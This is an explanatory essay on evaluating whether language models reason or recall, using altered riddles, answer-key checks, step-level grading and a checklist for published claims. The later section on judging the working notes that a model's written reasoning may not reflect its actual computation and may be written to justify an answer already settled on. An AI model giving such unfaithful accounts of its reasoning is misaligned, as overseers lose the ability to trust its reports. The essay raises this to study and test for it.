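An excuse for a model's failure also has to fit that failure. Models used to miscount the letter r in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks rather than letter by letter. That doesn't explain why a model would overlook the word "dead", which it can usually repeat when asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model unable to answer in the required format may still show its competence in the probabilities it gives to different continuations. But Ullman measured those probabilities in his popcorn test, and the model still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

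Whether interference from memory is only a lapse depends on which ability is being tested. A model that recites the usual answer to an altered version of Newcomb's problem may well be able to calculate expected values, but it has failed to judge the case as written. Grzankowski and colleagues use the term "specificity problem" for the difficulty of deciding how narrowly to define an ability.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute that involves the same difficulty. Language models did well on puzzles about how a row of letters changes, but worse when Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the order of the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version also requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. Giving the models a counting tool would test that reply. If it is right,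 the drop in performance should disappear.

Firestone also describes three ways to make comparisons with people fair: put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or give each a version of the task that suits it. For altered questions, the important difference is how well each knows the originals, so a fair comparison might test people on an altered story of Noah's Ark and models on an altered surgeon riddle. Buckner (2019) adds in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics often judge machines against an inflated picture of human ability. In philosophy, that would mean comparing a model's immediate reply with a published article that took its author a year.

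A lapse can harm someone who relies on a model's advice as much as a missing ability can. Competence still matters, because no test can cover every case that will come up. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, a group including its philosopher Joshua May and researchers at Google DeepMind argued in *Nature* that evidence of moral competence would probably be the best evidence of reliable performance at scale, but that current tests don't provide evidence of moral competence.

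### Judging the working as well as the answer

A model can reach a right answer by recall or a wrong one through a lapse, so *Measuring AI Reasoning* recommends testing how the model reached its answer. The paper sorts evidence into levels. Level 0 studies report only final answers. Level 1 studies also show the model's working but don't test it, and level 2 studies check whether the steps are right.

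Two measures summarise those checks. The step validity rate is the share of correct steps in each solution, averaged over all solutions, and the verified solution rate is the share of solutions in which every step is correct. If a model writes ten steps for each of two puzzles, and gets all ten right in one and nine in the other, the step validity rate is (1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.95, but the verified solution rate is 0.5. The verified solution rate suits altered versions better because one step copied from the original can make the answer wrong.

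No program can check whether five lives outweigh one, so the guide accepts a judge with written criteria as a weaker substitute in moral cases. A grader can still check the factual steps, such as whether anyone on the track is alive, and errors carried over from the original version usually show up there.

The main objection is that the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, as the experiment with deleted steps suggested. The guide therefore suggests a third measure, the share of deliberate edits to the reasoning that change the answer as expected. For example, in the $1,001 version of Newcomb's problem, a tester could edit the reasoning so that one box pays $1,010.01 on average and both pay $990.99. A model that relies on the calculation should then take one box.

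A low rate is ambiguous, though, because a careful model may spot the inserted mistake and correct it. The test also requires access to the working, which some companies hide. In response to the objection, the guide recommends that researchers measure and improve how well the working reflects the computation, rather than assuming that it does or dismissing the working altogether. That is reasonable, but working is better evidence that a model made a carry-over error than that it didn't. If the working includes a detail found only in the original, the model drew on the original somewhere. Working without such details is weaker evidence of reasoning, because a model could write it to justify an answer it had already settled on.

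The guide also recommends measuring accuracy at several length limits, which could show whether longer reasoning leads a model away from right answers. If it solves 70% of the variants when it has to stop early and 50% when it can continue, some of the extra reasoning is probably making its answers worse.

### Questions to ask of a published claim

Anyone who reads that a model "just pattern-matches" or "really reasons" can ask:

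- Which ability is the claim about? A riddle test can support "it misreads altered riddles" but not "it can't reason about ethics".
- Would a careful reader accept the answer key, or does the variant have a second reasonable answer?
- Did the model get the original right, and how many times did the testers run each version?
- Did the testers keep only variants that some model had failed, which inflates the error rate?
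- Did the model pass context-shifted controls for the same variants it failed? Without them, "just pattern-matches" may really mean "can't solve this".
- Were the variants, or many similar ones, online before the model's training ended? If so, a pass is weak evidence for "really reasons".
- Which model did they test, with what length limit and form of reply, and was thinking mode on?
- Did anyone check the working, and did changing it change the answer?
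- If the claim compares the model with people, did those people know the originals?
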